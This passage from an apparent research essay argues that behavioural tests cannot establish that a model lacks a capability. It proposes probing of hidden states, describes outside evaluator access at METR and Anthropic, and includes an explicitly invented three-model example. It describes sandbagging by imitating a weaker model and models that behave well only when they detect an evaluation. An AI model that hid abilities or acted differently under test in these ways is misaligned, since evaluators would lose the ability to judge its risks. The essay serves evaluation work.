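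A pass therefore sets a minimum, but no maximum, on what the model can distinguish. Mahran makes this exact with an "echo test", in which the grader sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that input. A model that passes on every input must draw every distinction the grader draws. No other test that this grader can mark reveals more about which distinctions the model draws. The echo test does not measure skill, since a program that copies its input also passes.

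The result implies that a detector which treats failure as a sign of concealment would flag an honestly weaker model and clear one that hides extra ability. The weaker model fails somewhere, while the concealing model passes every time because it imitates the grader. Mahran suggests including honestly weak models in any trial of a concealment detector, to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

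Mahran shows that a model can in principle copy a weaker model's replies exactly, in which case no behavioural test can tell the two apart. The proof establishes only that a perfect imitation exists, not that a real model could compute it or would know the weaker model well enough to try, so it counts less against asking for stronger elicitation than it seems to. Further training also changes the weights, and the changed model may not continue the imitation. Mahran discusses earlier findings that adding random noise to the weights can expose deliberate underperformance, and that elicitation can recover a locked ability.

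Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, derives a similar limit from the fact that every test is finite. If two models behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere, the test can't tell them apart. Stated this way, the theorem is nearly true by definition, but it matters in practice because a model may pick up cues that it is being tested, and the tested situations then differ systematically from the untested ones.

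In the paper's toy example, agents cross a grid with deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the real layouts do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another fails without the guardrails, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. All three can cross safely in every test. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to build a version of Llama-3.2-3B that complies when the prompt explicitly signals an evaluation, but less reliably when the signals are only implicit.

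How far a model's behaviour can change depends on how well it can recognise a test:

|P(action in real use) − P(action in tests)| ≤ √(2 · I)

Here I is the mutual information between what the model sees and whether it is being tested, measured with natural logarithms, for an equal mix of tests and real use. If a cue lets the model guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the limit is 0.20, so a model that never takes a harmful action in tests could still take it in up to 20% of real cases. To lower the limit to 1%, the tests would have to be realistic enough that the model guessed correctly no more than about 50.5% of the time. In Manek's study, Gemma 2 2B was right 77% of the time when asked. More realistic tests help, but by themselves they can't rule out rare and catastrophic actions.

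Neither paper shows that hidden states solve the problem. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but leaves open whether any internal feature reliably indicates that a model is well-behaved.

### Could probes inflate claims about capability?

A sceptic can object that this approach treats anything a probe can read as something the model can do. A large model's hidden states carry traces of many subjects, so an evaluator with enough probes could find a signal for almost anything. A company could then advertise skills its product doesn't have, and a regulator could hold back a harmless model.

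The rule for product claims addresses the first worry, since a probe's accuracy never counts as the product's accuracy. An evaluation report should list the two accuracies in separate columns and label only the product's accuracy as performance.

The second worry is more serious. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an evaluator who ran one probe for each of 40 skills a model lacks would expect about two false alarms, and would get at least one 87% of the time if the errors were independent. Evaluators should therefore name the skills in advance and report every probe they ran. Even then, as the table of suspicions shows, a positive result can leave a large chance that the model doesn't have the knowledge, so it should lead to more elicitation, not a verdict. Evaluators will sometimes spend a few extra weeks testing a harmless model, but developers can't recall weights once the public has downloaded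 them.

The sceptic is right that elicitation could go on forever, because an evaluator can always propose another prompt. The evaluator and the developer should therefore agree beforehand on how much elicitation is enough. If that much elicitation still doesn't produce what the probe found, the report should include both the probe's result and the failed attempts, so that the people who decide on the release can weigh them.

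### A procedure in eight steps

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. A fixed order of work doesn't solve that problem, but it does make choosing the claim after seeing the results harder. The steps below start with the evidence that is easiest to gather and end with the hardest.

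1. Write down the claim and the exact labels. A careless marking rule can create a gap by itself: in Villuri and colleagues' audit, keyword matching accepted almost three times as many written answers as AI judges did. Sort the questions into groups that share a source or a structure.

2. Score the text. Use the prompt and the method of token selection that the claim is about, and record both. Count replies that ignore the required format separately from wrong answers.

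3. Score the probabilities. Calculate the AUC of the margin, fit a threshold on some groups and test it on the others. If the interface returns only text, estimate the margin from repeated samples where it is small enough.

4. Try worked examples, follow-up questions and written reasoning. Any classifier trained on these outputs should get the same labelled questions as the probe will get.

5. Run text-only baselines. Train one classifier on the questions and another on the questions together with whatever the model wrote before the point where the probe will read it.

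6. Train the probe on some groups and test it on the rest. Choose the layer without looking at the test groups, and include a fact the model is known to have, so that a null result means something.

7. Intervene. Push the hidden state along the probe's direction, compare the effect with that of a random push of the same length, and count the right answers that become wrong as well as the errors that disappear.

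8. Report every level on the same questions, with intervals.

If a fitted threshold shows that a model can do what its developer says it can't, the developer's claim is false, and the evaluator can stop without using a probe.

The gap itself is

gap = AUC of the probe − AUC of the best output method

An evaluator can inflate either term without noticing. Choosing the best layer by its score on the test questions makes the gap look larger than it is, and choosing the best of ten prompts the same way makes it look smaller. The evaluator should make both choices on the training groups.

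Intervals need care because questions from one group tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation for groups of equal size is

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where n is the total, k is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Villuri and colleagues had 1,200 conclusions from 30 logical structures, or 40 for each. If ρ were 0.1, those 1,200 would carry about as much information as 245 independent questions, and the 95% interval around an accuracy of 50% would widen from 2.8 percentage points either way to 6.3.

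A simple way to estimate the uncertainty in the gap is to redraw whole groups of questions at random a few thousand times and recalculate everything on each draw. The evaluator should calculate the gap within each draw, because the probe and the outputs often fail on the same questions, and comparing two separate intervals ignores that overlap.

### Three models that all score 50%

In this invented example, a developer claims that none of its three models can tell a sound laboratory procedure from a faulty one. The evaluator has 400 procedures, half of which contain a change that would make them fail. The procedures are variations on 40 originals, and the variations on each original form a group. For each procedure, a model writes a one-sentence comment and then answers YES if the procedure would work or NO if it would not. All three models are right 50% of the time, which is no better than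 guessing. Model A always answers YES, while the other two give both answers.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| AUC of follow-up questions | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| AUC of text baseline (question and comment) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Intervention effect | 38 points | 31 points | 1 point |

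The intervention effect is how much more often answers switched to match a push along the probe's direction than after a random push. A classifier that reads only the questions has an AUC of 0.55 for every model because all the models get the same questions. The text baseline differs between models because each model writes its own comments.

For Model A, the outputs are enough. The gap is 0.93 − 0.91 = 0.02, and if its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.05, it may not exist at all. The margin also shows roughly what a fitted threshold would achieve. If the margins for sound and faulty procedures follow two bell curves of equal width, then

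best accuracy = Φ(z / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point with a share equal to the AUC below it. An AUC of 0.91 gives about 83%. As a check, the same formula gives 80% for the smallest model on the logic task, and Villuri and colleagues measured 81%.

The developer's claim about Model A is therefore false, although the current product is useless for checking procedures. The next step is to fit the threshold, confirm the 83% on new groups, and assess Model A's risks as a model that can do the task.

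Model B has a gap of 0.88 − 0.61 = 0.27. The interval runs from 0.18 to 0.36, so chance doesn't explain the gap, and neither the questions nor the comments reveal the answer. The intervention shows that later layers respond to the direction the probe found, but not that they normally use it. The claim that Model B can't do the task is unsupported, and nobody should approve a release that depends on that claim.

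The evaluator should then train a copy of Model B on half of the original procedures and test it on the other half. Training might teach the skill from scratch, so the evaluator should give the same training to a similar model in which a probe finds nothing. If Model B's copy reaches 80% after a few dozen examples and the other model stays near 50%, Model B was probably close to having the ability before training. If both stay near 50%, the developer's case is stronger, but the evaluator should still report the probe's result.

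Model C's probe scores well on its own but slightly below the text baseline's 0.80, a gap of −0.01. The evaluator reads the comments and finds that Model C tends to quote the oddest-sounding sentence in each procedure, and the altered sentences often sound odd. The model may therefore be detecting strange wording without knowing any chemistry, and the probe may be picking up information from the comment. Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction barely changes its answers.

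This doesn't clear Model C, because the test was too easy to game. The evaluator should reword the faulty steps so that they read as ordinarily as the correct ones, remove the comments and repeat the whole procedure. If the probe then scores 0.52 with an interval that includes 0.5, the evaluator should conclude that these tools found nothing. That result is more reassuring if the same kind of probe found the facts that Model C is known to have.

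### What outside evaluators can see

Only someone with access to hidden states can tell Model B from Model C. Until recently, few outsiders had much access of any kind. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that external evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers this inadequate because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, safety depends partly on the company's own procedures, and models may recognise tests. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator.

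The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, shows how access has changed over 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using public documents, its own measurements of the model's abilities and some evidence Anthropic had not published.

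In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that the public version left out also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence had suggested.

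Outputs are the weakest support for claims of absence, including judgments that rest on a model's limited capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly makes such a claim as the first part of its case, stating that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists as a limitation that those capabilities, and the models' awareness of being tested, may exceed what the company believes. Reviewers who have only a document can check whether such an argument is coherent, but they can't run a probe or train a copy of the model.

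METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The extra access may have made this sharper finding possible, but the two reviews are hard to compare because they covered different risks.

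Under a separate arrangement that goes further, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees. It announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), three weeks before the November review. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need permission to publish.

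Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Reuters doesn't report whether the team can record hidden states. The number of layers and the length of each vector are part of the architecture, so if that limit is read strictly, the team would have difficulty building its own probes. It might have to rely on Anthropic's probes, and would then need to check how the company chose the layers, labels and test groups.

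European rules push companies towards outside evaluation but don't settle how deep it must go. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must have independent external evaluators test their models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies show this similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores. Models A, B and C have identical scores, so such comparisons can't establish that two models hold the same dangerous knowledge.

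Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information and access to models as part of enforcement, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This access is more useful for this purpose if it includes hidden states and permission to train a copy of the model, not just a private account for asking questions.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that a draft bill Anthropic shared with the US Congress is a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. The draft would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. One critic, Nathan Calvin, thinks it would also make it very hard for the government to block a model. In any federal law, a right to test models wouldn't by itself let an evaluator record hidden states, so lawmakers who want that evidence would do well to mention it explicitly.

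### What deeper access costs

Confidentiality is the most obvious problem. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of computing power and training. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. After METR's November review, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made the work harder for readers to check, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions partly by saying that explaining what drives the company's progress would help others to speed up.

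That argument is reasonable for a training recipe but much weaker for the figures in the eight steps, because an AUC, a text baseline and the size of an intervention's effect reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. If a company won't let hidden states leave its systems, the evaluator could supply the questions and the probing code but keep the test labels private. The company would run the code and return only a score for each question, and the evaluator would calculate the AUC. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the company ran the released model, and could check, for instance, that the same run reproduced the public product's answers.

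Labour may be the tighter limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compares METR's team with the large groups of resident examiners at big banks, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Careful probing would add to their work, since each dangerous subject needs expert labels, matched pairs of questions and a fair attempt at elicitation. Following the steps in order saves some of this work, because evaluators can stop before the most laborious ones for a model like A. Probing makes most sense where the possible harm is severe and the outputs don't settle the question.

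Evaluators also have to rebuild their probes for each model and recheck them when the prompt changes, although Bakker and Louizos's portable probes avoid some of this work. Following Apollo's advice to test models throughout development would require probes for many more versions.

Fitting a linear probe takes little computation. The questions, labels, groups and question-only baseline take more work to produce, but an evaluator can reuse them as long as they stay out of the developer's training data. For each new version of the model, the evaluator needs to set the threshold, fit the probe and run the intervention again. A probe result should therefore state which model version and prompt it applies to, and it should no longer be treated as current once the developer trains the model further.
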